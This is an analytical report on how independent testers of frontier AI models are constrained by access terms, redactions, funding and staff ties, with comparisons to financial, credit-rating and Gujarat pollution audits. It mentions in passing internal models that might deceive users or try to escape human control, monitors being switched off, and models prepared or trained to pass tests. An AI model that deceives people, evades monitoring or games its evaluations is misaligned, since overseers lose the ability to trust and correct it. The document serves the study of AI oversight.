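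Transluce's agreement leaves a larger gap between what the tester may examine and what it may publish. Transluce will be able to examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may publish results only about released models. If the internal model deceives its users and the released ones do not, the public report could be accurate but misleading. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, and Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to it. The committee will be able to compare the full report with the public one, which is a useful check, but its members belong to the organisation that oversees OpenAI.

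### What redaction costs the reader

In the honest-reporting condition, redaction lowers p, the chance that a false pass comes to light. Other experts who read the evidence may notice that it doesn't support the conclusion, but they can't check evidence the developer has removed. If p fell from one in ten to one in fifty, the loss from exposure needed to make honest reporting worthwhile for the tester would be five times as large.

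Honest mistakes also become harder to find. METR's November assessment of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic then redacted. METR warned that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, but no other team can see it to check whether it would read it differently. METR also could not clearly describe some of the redactions without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

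Cotra (2026), who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that secrecy does wider damage while the science is so immature. Researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and developers rarely make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or reject. A reader who trusts the accounting rules can accept a short opinion from a financial auditor, but AI researchers still have to work out the rules, and they can hardly do that from conclusions alone.

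METR has nevertheless published unwelcome conclusions under these terms. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic, published the same day, prompted calls for new regulation, according to NPR. But METR is well known, and Anthropic had just publicly promised to cooperate with it, so cutting off its access would have been embarrassing. A small, little-known tester would have less protection.

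### Talking to the developer's staff

Some of the most useful evidence about a developer is what its employees know. An engineer may know that a monitoring system often breaks, even if no document records it. Apollo can speak to OpenAI's staff, but it cannot publish information from those conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for two weeks. Apollo can ask OpenAI to confirm this. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can search the monitoring records and publish the finding if they show the gap. Without such records, Apollo can tell readers only that OpenAI declined to provide an attestation and how that limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule has some merit, because the engineer may be wrong and a formal statement makes the company answerable for its accuracy. But it also lets OpenAI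 block publication of facts that leave no written record.

OpenAI also decides in advance which employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. An employee with a safety complaint would presumably hesitate to raise it on those terms. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that staff interviews help evaluators find their blind spots. Von Arx also objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where employees discuss their work. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. A written rule that tells employees exactly what they may share with a named tester, and protects them if they follow it, would help both sides.

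### The critics and the companies

Mowshowitz welcomed the OpenAI pilots because the partners were credible and OpenAI had invited them voluntarily. But the terms fell well short of Altman's promise in September, which OpenAI's announcement did not mention. OpenAI instead presented the pilots as fulfilling the White House accord, a claim Mowshowitz considered plausible. He worried that OpenAI was quietly replacing a strong commitment with a weaker one.

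EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported on 4 December that Apollo thought OpenAI had narrowed the project, possibly too far for Apollo to reach a conclusion. Alex Meinke, who leads Apollo's research, said OpenAI had reduced the job to one part of one model's training. Apollo complained less than three weeks after announcing the four-month pilot, when it still needed OpenAI's cooperation for nearly all of the work. This is some evidence that Apollo has a real right to describe the limits on its work. Readers also have advance warning not to treat an inconclusive report as a clean one.

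Gyges (2026) goes further in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and answers no. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. This is a serious flaw in the comparison, because a bank cannot send its supervisor away over a critical report. Still, a tester without authority can inform the public, as METR's November reports did. Gyges wrote before METR began its embedded work, and the terms announced in October only partly address the objection. Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's conclusions, but the announcement did not remove its power to end the arrangement.

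The companies have real reasons to limit access. Anthropic says that some safety information could help malicious actors and that other material, such as details of its computing and training, is commercially sensitive. It said it redacted parts of METR's November report to avoid giving away information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a safety concern as well as a commercial one if faster progress by rivals would be dangerous. Developers may also have legal duties to protect customers' conversations or a partner's data, even when a tester wants to see them.

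Addressing these concerns does not require giving the developer the final say over what a report contains. Testers can meet many of the security concerns themselves. METR, for instance, checks the backgrounds of new staff, limits model access to the people working on those models, and has its own security tested at least once a year. The concern about rivals is harder to settle because somebody has to judge whether a given paragraph would help them, and the developer currently makes that judgement.

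Testers need secrecy as well. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that both sides have information to protect and explores cryptographic and hardware-based ways to protect it. If a developer learns a tester's questions in advance, it can train the model to answer them, perhaps without meaning to. Embedded evaluators are more exposed because they often work on the developer's machines. OpenAI has sometimes agreed not to retain testers' data, which would be a sensible default.

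### Making access a right

The most direct remedy is a law that guarantees qualified testers access. If a developer could not lawfully exclude a tester for a critical report, q would fall and access would no longer work as a reward. A tester could still lose its right to access for leaking secrets, but only if a regulator or court found that it had leaked them. Such a law would need to cover internal models and records, since anyone with an account can already test a released model to some extent.

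Without legislation, developers and testers could still publish their contracts. They mostly publish summaries, which can omit important clauses. They could also adopt a standard contract, so that small testers would not have to negotiate alone with much larger companies. It should rule out vetoes on publication and let an independent person with suitable security clearance settle disputes over redactions. That person could approve a short public description of any redacted finding, such as "a serious failure of monitoring during training", which would tell readers how bad the problem was without giving rivals much they could use.

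A public notice when an engagement ends would prevent silent exits. Publicly traded American companies already have to give one when they change financial auditors. They must state whether the auditor resigned or was dismissed, describe certain disagreements, and ask the former auditor for a letter saying whether it agrees with their account. An AI developer could follow the same procedure without revealing anything about its models. Some developers would probably give vague reasons such as "changing priorities", but the tester could then publicly dispute them.

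A simpler solution for free tokens is for a tester to accept them only for evaluating the developer that provides them and buy any others it needs at the ordinary price. This would take money METR now spends on other things, but a developer that took offence could do less harm to its wider research.

### What the European code requires

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to making access a right. Its chapter on safety and security applies to models that pose systemic risk, the most capable ones, whose failures could cause large-scale harm. Signatories must bring in qualified outsiders to evaluate such a model unless it is at least as safe as one already assessed or they can find nobody qualified. A developer that relies on the second exception must have made a proper effort to find evaluators, such as a public call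 for applicants open for 20 business days.

Once a model is on the market, a separate commitment requires the developer to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version, to its written reasoning where available, and to a version with the fewest safeguards. The exemption for similarly safe models applies too. The developer may not train its models on the evaluators' tests without permission, which protects the tests from the problem described above.

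The code also forbids signatories to retaliate, legally or technically, against these evaluators for testing or for publishing their findings. In return, evaluators must not misuse personal data, disrupt the service or endanger public safety, and they must follow the developer's procedure for disclosing faults. That procedure cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days (about six weeks), except in unusual cases, such as when publishing a fault would materially increase the risk.

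A signatory that follows the code therefore cannot treat free access to a released model as a favour to be withdrawn after a harsh report. But free access starts only when a model reaches the market, so it does not cover models kept for internal use, which worry embedded evaluators most. Developers also set the criteria for choosing among applicants, which leaves them some room to prefer friendly evaluators. And companies can decline to sign, as Meta did in 2025, although they must still show that they meet the underlying EU law in some other way.

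## Shared staff, investors and donors

A tester with guaranteed access and no fee can still have ties to the company it examines. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI, but its *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that donations from OpenAI employees made up 6% of its 2025 revenue, and donations from employees of Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, made up 32%. Rules about fees do not cover these donations, and they do not cover shared staff or investors either. Testers hire developers' former staff and lose their own staff to developers, and at least one tester has had a developer among its investors.

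### People who move between developers and testers

An auditor who helped build a developer's monitoring system two years ago may find it hard to report that the system never worked. They may also have friends at the company or own shares in it. Some people leave a developer on bad terms and might be too harsh when they audit it.

A future job is a more direct temptation. Suppose an evaluator who earns $250,000 a year is discussing a $1 million-a-year job with the developer. Over four years the move is worth $3 million, so a harsh report that cut the chance of getting the job by 30 percentage points would cost the evaluator $900,000 on average. If one false pass in ten is discovered, honesty is more profitable only if discovery would cost the evaluator personally more than $9 million, and hardly anyone has that much to lose, however large their employer is.

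Credit rating agencies have the same problem. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) studied analysts who left agencies to work for companies they had rated. Before moving, these analysts inflated their ratings of their future employers, relative to other agencies' ratings of the same companies, but did not inflate their ratings of other companies. In *The Job Rating Game*, Kempf (2020) found that analysts whom investment banks later hired had generally been more accurate than colleagues who rated similar products. So the hope of a better job may make analysts work harder in general but go easier on the company they hope to join. If AI evaluators behave similarly, taking them off assessments of that one company would remove most of the harm.

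Finance has rules for staff who move to a client. An American accountant who is considering a job with an audit client must tell the accounting firm and leave the audit until the job is no longer a possibility. If a member of the audit team becomes the client's chief financial officer, the firm generally cannot audit that client for a year. When a credit analyst joins a company whose debt they rated, the rating agency must review the analyst's work on that company from the previous year. An AI tester could copy this last rule with little effort by having a colleague recheck a departing evaluator's recent reports on the new employer and publishing any corrections.

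Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between the industry and auditing. Miles Brundage, the paper's lead author, left OpenAI in October 2024 and now runs AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI audits. A two-year cooling-off period would have kept him from auditing OpenAI until October 2026.

Friendships are harder to regulate. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some AI lab staff. Gyges praises METR's candour but doubts that METR could meet the standard for accountants, who would generally have a conflict if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing. American audit rules disqualify an auditor if certain relatives, including siblings and parents, hold accounting jobs at the client. The rules cover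 friends only through a general test of whether a reasonable investor would consider the auditor impartial. A ban on friendships would be unworkable in a field this small, but a tester could at least give the final say over a report to someone with no friends at the company.

### Shares and investments

An evaluator who owns $2 million of a developer's shares loses $100,000 if a harsh report lowers the share price by 5%. Former staff often hold such shares because AI companies pay partly in equity, and these holders may not be able to sell freely until the company lists on a stock exchange.

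Like Apollo Research, Transluce bars people with a financial interest in a developer from evaluating it. Transluce's rule counts interests held through a spouse or dependent, but it applies only to "significant" interests, a term the policy doesn't define. American audit rules are stricter and bar everyone on the audit team from directly owning any of the client's shares. Transluce itself holds no equity in AI developers.

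A developer can also own part of a tester. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its assessors. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) uses this case to criticise the testers' rules on conflicts. If Anthropic still holds its stake, it part-owns a company studying a competitor's models during training. Goodfire would then have a financial reason to please an investor that might benefit from bad news about OpenAI. OpenAI might also worry that its secrets could reach Anthropic, even if Goodfire never passed any on.

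The danger depends on Anthropic's rights in Goodfire. A small shareholding without a board seat would give it little influence, and Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. OpenAI's reported attempt to buy Goodfire may well create a stronger incentive in the other direction. A reader of Goodfire's findings would still want to know how large Anthropic's stake is and whether it carries voting rights or access to internal information. Anthropic could also sell the stake or give up those rights while Goodfire works at OpenAI.

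### Donors whose wealth depends on AI companies

Donations from a developer's employees could influence a tester because a harsh report on the developer could lower the value of the employees' shares or anger them, and either could reduce their giving. Suppose a tester raises $10 million a year, 32% of it from one developer's staff. If a harsh report lowers the developer's value by 5% and the donors cut their giving in proportion, the tester loses $160,000 a year. If donors who provide a quarter of the $3.2 million stop giving in anger, it loses $800,000 a year. Anger is the larger risk in this example, though many separate donors are less likely to leave together than a single client is to cancel a contract. The effect through share prices would be larger if the tester recommended halting the developer's training altogether.

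Most of this money, in Transluce's case, comes from employees of Anthropic, which it is not currently assessing. If these gifts have any effect, they might make Transluce harsher on OpenAI, and they would be a bigger concern if it assessed Anthropic. Transluce's policy requires it to disclose, with each set of findings, whether it has received money from the developer, its immediate competitors or their employees. The policy counts only people who worked for a developer when they gave, so a gift from someone who had left Anthropic a month earlier with valuable shares would not count towards the 32%.

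METR refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. This is the clearest rule of its kind among the testers discussed here, and it means turning away many of the people most interested in METR's work. But METR's donation page mentions only employees, so the rule does not obviously exclude investors or former staff who still own shares.

AVERI accepts donations from employees at leading AI companies, which METR refuses. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that these donations are part of the $7.5 million AVERI had raised towards a goal of $13 million. Brundage describes the donors as people who "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. That may well be true, since an employee who wanted to protect a company from scrutiny would be unlikely to fund a campaign for audits.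 But AVERI mostly influences the rules for auditing, and a donor's interests could affect those rules without changing any particular finding. Staff at a large developer, for example, might prefer standards that smaller rivals would struggle to afford. Another funder, the insurer AIUC, would benefit if audits became routine.

Foundations can bring in the same interests less visibly. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research, one of two organisations OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack, runs on a $36 million grant from the foundation Coefficient Giving. The foundation's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public as planned. Stan concludes that independent scrutiny of AI increasingly depends on the value of AI companies.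 This argument is stronger for the field's future than for Redwood's investigation, because money already paid does not disappear when share prices fall. Donors can reduce their influence by paying several years' funding in advance, and testers can cap the share of income they accept from people with large stakes in any one developer.

### AEF-1 and the open letter

Testers have written some rules for themselves. In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, or *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, a standard and checklist. The Forum is a network of twelve organisations, and Transluce's *Governance* page states that Transluce founded and chairs it. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were among the first to adopt the standard. The table lists its main clauses on conflicts of interest, as Bak-Coleman and Transluce describe them.

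| Clause | Requirement | What it leaves open | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | The developer under test has no organisational or financial control over the tester | Control by a rival developer | Bak-Coleman |
| 2.3 | The tester publishes and follows a conflict-of-interest policy | How strict the policy is | Transluce |
| 2.4 | The tester clearly discloses potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation | Whether anyone must step aside | Bak-Coleman |
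| 2.4(3) | The tester discloses equity stakes, including a competitor's stake in the tester | Whether a competitor may hold the stake | Bak-Coleman |
| 2.4(5) | The tester states whether evaluation staff also work for the developer or its direct competitors | Past jobs, past consulting and job offers | Bak-Coleman |

Clause 2.4 is broad enough to cover almost any potential conflict, including a job offer from the developer. But busy people tend to answer only the questions on a checklist, so the specific questions probably matter more than the general duty.

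The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of September 2026 is stricter than AEF-1 on ownership. It states that frontier AI companies should not own or govern embedded evaluators, which rules out ownership by a rival as well as by the developer under test. A minority investment like Anthropic's in Goodfire would probably still be acceptable if it gave Anthropic no say in running the company. The letter also calls for funding that continues after an unflattering report, and for developers to admit several testers and let them explain where their conclusions differ. Having several testers would help with the ties described above, because testers with different donors and former employers are less likely to share the same bias. The letter requires conflicts to be disclosed and mitigated in general, but sets no specific limits on past employment or donations.

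### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 28 November 2026) argues that the Forum's members are too close to the industry to count as independent. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund testers, and staff move among the companies, charities and testers. Rajiv Dattani, for instance, is a board member and former chief operating officer of METR, a tester, and was a founding adviser to Transluce, another tester. He also co-founded AIUC, an insurer that would benefit from more testing. These links do not show that anyone has changed a finding, but Bak-Coleman argues that independence also depends on whether a reasonable outsider would trust the tester, and that the public would not trust oil or tobacco inspectors who had similar ties to those industries.

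The second post, on 3 December, turned to AEF-1. Bak-Coleman's main complaint is that clause 2.4(5) has no look-back period, meaning a stretch of past employment that a tester must disclose. The post gives three examples:

- One evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR correctly answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment.
- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to METR's May 2026 report on risks at several companies, including OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention the earlier job.
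- Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on AI persuasion and contributed to its published safety report on the model GPT-4o. Hewitt later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated how GPT-4o and other models handle mental health.

The first case is the most serious, because the evaluator still had something to gain. METR had told readers about the talks, though the checklist question did not require it to, and Bak-Coleman's source is METR's own list of disclosures. The test in METR's conflict policy is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Many people probably would if an evaluator had a pending job with the company under assessment, and a financial auditor in that position would have had to leave the project.

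The other two cases are weaker. METR lists Cunningham among its technical staff, but Bak-Coleman reports only a credit for "evaluations and infrastructure", which need not have involved judging OpenAI. Hewitt's earlier work concerned a different risk from the one Transluce studied. Transluce's published policy bars people who currently work for a developer or have a significant financial interest in one, so it would not automatically have excluded Hewitt. Past consulting falls under a general duty to report possible conflicts. Readers might still reasonably want to know about both jobs.

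AEF-1 could fix much of this by changing one question to cover the past four years and any job under discussion. That question would have covered all three cases. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous four years, and the standard disclosure form for medical journals generally covers three.

Bak-Coleman also found gaps in how AEF-1 treats families and donors. In an invented example, a brother and sister start an AI company with money from their father. The brother gives his sister his shares and leaves to set up a testing organisation, which the father's charity funds. While his organisation is testing the company, the sister offers him a well-paid job. Bak-Coleman argues that no specific question in the checklist would reveal any of these ties. AEF-1 addresses direct equity held by a spouse or dependent, but the shareholder here is a sister,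 and the donor's stake in the company can stay hidden. Requiring major donors to declare large holdings in AI companies would expose such stakes, though some donors would rather stop giving than publish their finances.

### The shortage of people without ties

The usual defence of such ties is that few people can test frontier models, and most of them have worked for a developer or have friends who do. Former staff may also know which records to request and which internal claims to doubt. If strict rules excluded everyone with a tie, developers might have to hire testers who would miss the faults.

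The number of testers a rule excludes depends on its scope. Suppose 100 people are qualified to test frontier models, and half of them left one of five competing developers in the past four years, ten from each. A rule against assessing a former employer leaves 90 people available for any given assessment. If the rule also covers the former employer's competitors, only 50 remain. The narrower rule seems workable, but the broader one, which Bak-Coleman's concern about competitors would suggest, would seriously limit the supply of testers.

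As a compromise, the American Heart Association and American College of Cardiology let panel members with relevant ties to a company join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. A tie is relevant if the company makes a product that competes with one under discussion. Similarly, a former OpenAI engineer could tell a testing team where to look while colleagues decided what the evidence showed.

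Testers can also learn where a developer's arguments are weak through their own research, without having worked for it. When METR criticised the staff survey behind Anthropic's risk report in May 2026, it drew partly on its earlier research, which had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Testers who do more research of this kind will have less need for former insiders.

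### Whether disclosure reduces bias

Most of the rules above rely on disclosure, which is cheap and excludes nobody, but it has to come in time. In November 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. OpenAI had paid for the work, but its contract barred Epoch from disclosing this until around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model that December. The announcement included a record score on FrontierMath. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know that OpenAI was paying. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and had agreed only verbally not to train on them.

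Nobody showed that OpenAI had cheated. Epoch later published a score of about 10% for the released version of o3, below the 25% OpenAI had announced for an earlier version under different conditions, so it was evidently willing to publish a result its funder would not have liked. But for more than a month, people who relied on the test could not take OpenAI's involvement into account, and the other developers that used it did not know that a competitor had seen the answers. Epoch acknowledged that it should have negotiated harder for the right to be open about OpenAI's role.

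Even prompt disclosure of a conflict of interest can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to guess the value of coins in jars they had seen only briefly, using suggestions from advisers who had a better view. Advisers who earned more when the guess was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more when the guess was too high suggested about $20 if the guessers did not know this, and about $24 if they did. Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice too little, and their guesses were less accurate than those of guessers who did not. Advisers may have exaggerated to offset the expected discount, or felt freer to mislead people who had been warned. An AI tester has less room to exaggerate because it must support its conclusions with evidence, at least where the developer has not redacted that evidence.

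Experts do not always make use of disclosures either. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial at a medical journal that covered nearly 1,500 papers. Reviewers who received the authors' conflict disclosures with a paper gave almost the same ratings as reviewers who did not. A reviewer who learns that an author has consulted for a drug company still does not know how much to adjust the results. A customer of an AI company who reads that 32% of a tester's revenue came from Anthropic staff has much the same problem.

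Disclosure seems to work better when the person disclosing a conflict can still avoid it. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) found that advisers who could choose whether to accept a conflict were more likely to refuse it if they had to disclose it. An AI evaluator who knows that the report will mention any job talks with the developer may put off those talks until the report is finished.

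## Letting someone other than the developer choose and pay

Disclosure leaves the developer free to hire whichever tester it likes, whereas *assignment* leaves that choice to a regulator, another body or a lottery. Reformers usually combine assignment with a common fund that pays the testers, because a developer that controlled the money could still reward a friendly tester it hadn't picked. The best evidence on this combination comes from a randomised experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

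### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered plants with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. The plant hired and paid the auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's air and water, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor that filed false reports.

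Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, auditors must often have skipped some measurements.

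The researchers worked with the regulator on all 473 small and medium-sized plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat that they judged subject to these audits. They randomly chose 233 plants for a new system in 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 continued under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
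- A central pool paid every auditor the same fee, initially 45,000 rupees, which covered the cost of measuring pollution and left a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These were the backchecks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed the same.

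Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants audited under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for suspended particles, a form of air pollution, but these backchecks found that 59% exceeded it. The auditors' figures were just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, in 73% of cases, compared with 19% of the backchecks. Some very clean plants also received figures just below the limit, probably because making up a passing number was cheaper than measuring a low one.

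Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of the particle readings under the new system were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the backchecks.

Many audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. These firms reported more violations at plants the researchers assigned to them than at plants that hired them, so differences in honesty or skill between firms cannot explain the result.

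Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. J-PAL, the economists' own research centre, puts the reduction at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The reduction came mainly from water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimated reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

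The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution, so the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. These plants faced the greatest risk of penalties from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in under 10% of cases when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, and in more than 70% when it was above ten times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. They warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions, including one about how much harm the pollution would have done.

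### Which change did the work

The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed, because every plant in the new system received the whole package. In terms of the honest-reporting condition, the package lowered V and raised both p and L. With only 473 plants, testing each change separately would not have produced useful estimates.

They also expected some of the changes to fail alone. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in business despite the backchecks. If auditors earned more but nobody checked their work, they could keep the extra money and go on inventing readings. Proper audits cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per plant, and the new fee was only 21,000 higher than the old average. An auditor who cared only about profit would therefore often have made more money by taking the higher fee and still skipping the measurements, so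 the fee alone is an unlikely explanation.

Some separate evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus made auditors more honest. During the first year, the pollution that auditors reported at plants under the new system fell from season to season, probably because those plants were getting cleaner. When the bonus began at the start of the second year, reported pollution at these plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend, with no similar jump at the other plants. However, the researchers did not randomise the bonus's timing, so something else that changed then could have caused the jump. There is also tentative evidence that auditors at plants under the old system became more accurate after a backcheck of one of their clients.

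Neither comparison isolates the effect of assignment, so a government that copies assignment alone can't count on the same results. In 2015 Gujarat introduced software that assigns auditors at random across the state, so neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits a plant, and plants pay a fixed fee. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that the national rules issued in 2025 require random selection and bar auditors with financial, family or past consulting ties to a project. According to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025), the rules leave payment to later guidelines, so on their own they don't stop a plant from paying its auditor directly.

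### How frontier AI differs from a factory

A backcheck of a chimney produces a number to compare with the auditor's. Frontier testing has no such standard, because two careful teams could examine the same model and disagree about whether it would deceive its users. Someone else can still repeat individual tests or check that a report matches the tester's records, but it may be impossible to score a tester's overall judgement of risk for years.

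A fund could pay for accuracy by having a specialist train ten hidden faults into a copy of a model and giving testers a bonus for each one they found. It would also have to deduct something for false alarms, to stop testers from reporting imaginary faults. The developer would have to cooperate without revealing the faults, and testers might become good at finding planted faults while missing natural ones. This bonus would also break the AI Evaluator Forum's rule against rewards that depend on findings, at least if the rule is read literally. The rule should perhaps make an exception for pay based on an independent check, because such pay doesn't favour a pass over a fail.

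Gujarat also had dozens of largely interchangeable audit firms, and each audit took only three one-day visits. Frontier AI testers are few and specialised, and each may need months to get started at a new developer. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments might need to last longer than a year where auditors face such start-up costs. An AI tester with a three-year assignment would have time to learn and would not need the developer's approval to continue.

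The plants cleaned up because the regulator had the power to punish them. In the year before the study, the regulator had cut off utilities at about 10% of the plants. The White House accord creates no legal penalty for a developer that gets a bad report. More honest testing would still inform customers and the public, but there is less reason to expect developers to change their behaviour as the dirtiest plants did.

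Gujarat's plants also knew when the auditors would arrive and could run their pollution-control equipment that day. Assigning the auditor does not solve this problem. An AI developer could prepare a model for an assigned tester, or show the tester only its best-run project, unless the tester could ask for records and models without notice.

### Assigned credit ratings in the United States

After the financial crisis of 2007–08, American lawmakers tried to stop issuers from choosing who rated their complex debt. In May 2010 the Senate passed an amendment by Senator Al Franken that would have created a board to choose which agency gave each product its first rating. House and Senate negotiators weakened the amendment before it became part of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American reform law after the crisis.

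According to the law firm Chapman's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)*, the final version of the amendment required the SEC to study the conflicts of interest in credit rating and whether a public utility or an industry self-regulator could assign the rating agencies. The SEC then had to introduce the assignment system unless it decided that an alternative would better serve the public interest and protect investors, but the law set no deadline for that decision.

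The SEC delivered its report in December 2012. According to the law firm Orrick, the SEC considered three options: assigning agencies, changing an existing programme that lets other agencies see the data that the hired agency receives, and finding other ways to pay for ratings. It recommended a roundtable where supporters and critics could discuss these options. The SEC held it in May 2013, but no assignment system followed.

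Critics reasonably objected that an agency sure of getting work might have less reason to improve its methods, and that investors might take an assigned rating as a government endorsement. The law was also trying to make investors and regulators rely less on ratings. Nobody tried assignment, so these objections remain untested. The SEC's delay in deciding benefited the rating agencies and issuers that preferred the old system. A law on AI testing could avoid this by setting a date when assignment begins unless the regulator has already adopted something else.

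### Designated auditors in South Korea

South Korea has assigned financial auditors on a much larger scale, with less encouraging results than Gujarat's. Until 1984 the accountants' professional body assigned every company its auditor. *Does Regulator Selection of Auditors Improve Audit Quality?* (Bae, Kallapur and Rho, 2013) reports that this system had a reputation for poor audits because auditors had no incentive to improve. Companies could then choose their own auditors, but people blamed competition for continued low quality. In 1991 the regulator began to designate auditors for companies with warning signs such as heavy debt or a suspicious change of auditor.

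Bae and colleagues studied these designations between 1993 and 2008 and found no consistent evidence of better audits. The designated auditors worked fewer hours, and their clients made larger adjustments to profits that the state of the business did not explain. An earlier study by Kim and Yi had found smaller adjustments under designation. Bae and colleagues reproduced that result, but it changed when they also compared each company with itself in years when it had no designated auditor.

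This evidence is limited because the regulator did not choose companies at random, and a company's accounts may look worst in the years when the regulator steps in. Designation also usually lasted only one or two years, and 53% of companies kept the designated auditor once they could choose again. A designated auditor could therefore still hope to win the client by being agreeable. But Bae and colleagues found similar results for designations that lasted more than three years, after which the auditor had to leave, which suggests that hope of future work does not fully explain the results.

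Investors nevertheless seem to have trusted assigned auditors more. *Assigned Auditors and Market Valuation* used more than 4,000 yearly company records from 1994 to 2002 and found that investors responded more favourably to positive earnings when an assigned auditor had checked them. If Bae and colleagues are right that the audits were no better, some of this trust was misplaced. Readers might similarly place undeserved trust in an AI audit report labelled "independently assigned".

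Korea extended auditor designation after an accounting scandal at Daewoo Shipbuilding & Marine Engineering. Under the current rules, a listed company chooses its auditor for six years, and then the regulator designates one for the next three. The regulator can also designate one sooner if there are warning signs. Asia Economy's *FSS Issues Advance Notification of Auditor Designations to 1,230 Companies* (2025) reports that 506 of the designations for 2026 were made under the six-year rule and 724 for other reasons.

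Asia Economy's *Dimmed Accounting Reform* describes a Korean Accounting Association study, commissioned by the regulator, which found that average audit fees rose 84% between 2017 and 2021 while audit hours rose only 38%. Korea introduced standard audit hours and stricter audits of internal controls in the same period, so designation does not explain the whole increase. But fees charged by auditors designated under the six-year rule rose 45% in 2020 alone. Korean companies had to negotiate fees with an auditor they could not easily refuse, whereas the researchers in Gujarat fixed the fee when they assigned the auditor.

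The association found no clear improvement in quality. Companies did make smaller unexplained adjustments to profits in the year before a designated auditor arrived. Critics of the system argued that the coming change of auditor caused this, and would have done so even if the company had chosen the new auditor itself. Kim and Kim, in *Does Periodic Audit Firm Designation Improve Financial Reporting Quality?*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They found less evidence that companies were artificially smoothing their profits from year to year under the new system, and other measures of quality gave similar results.

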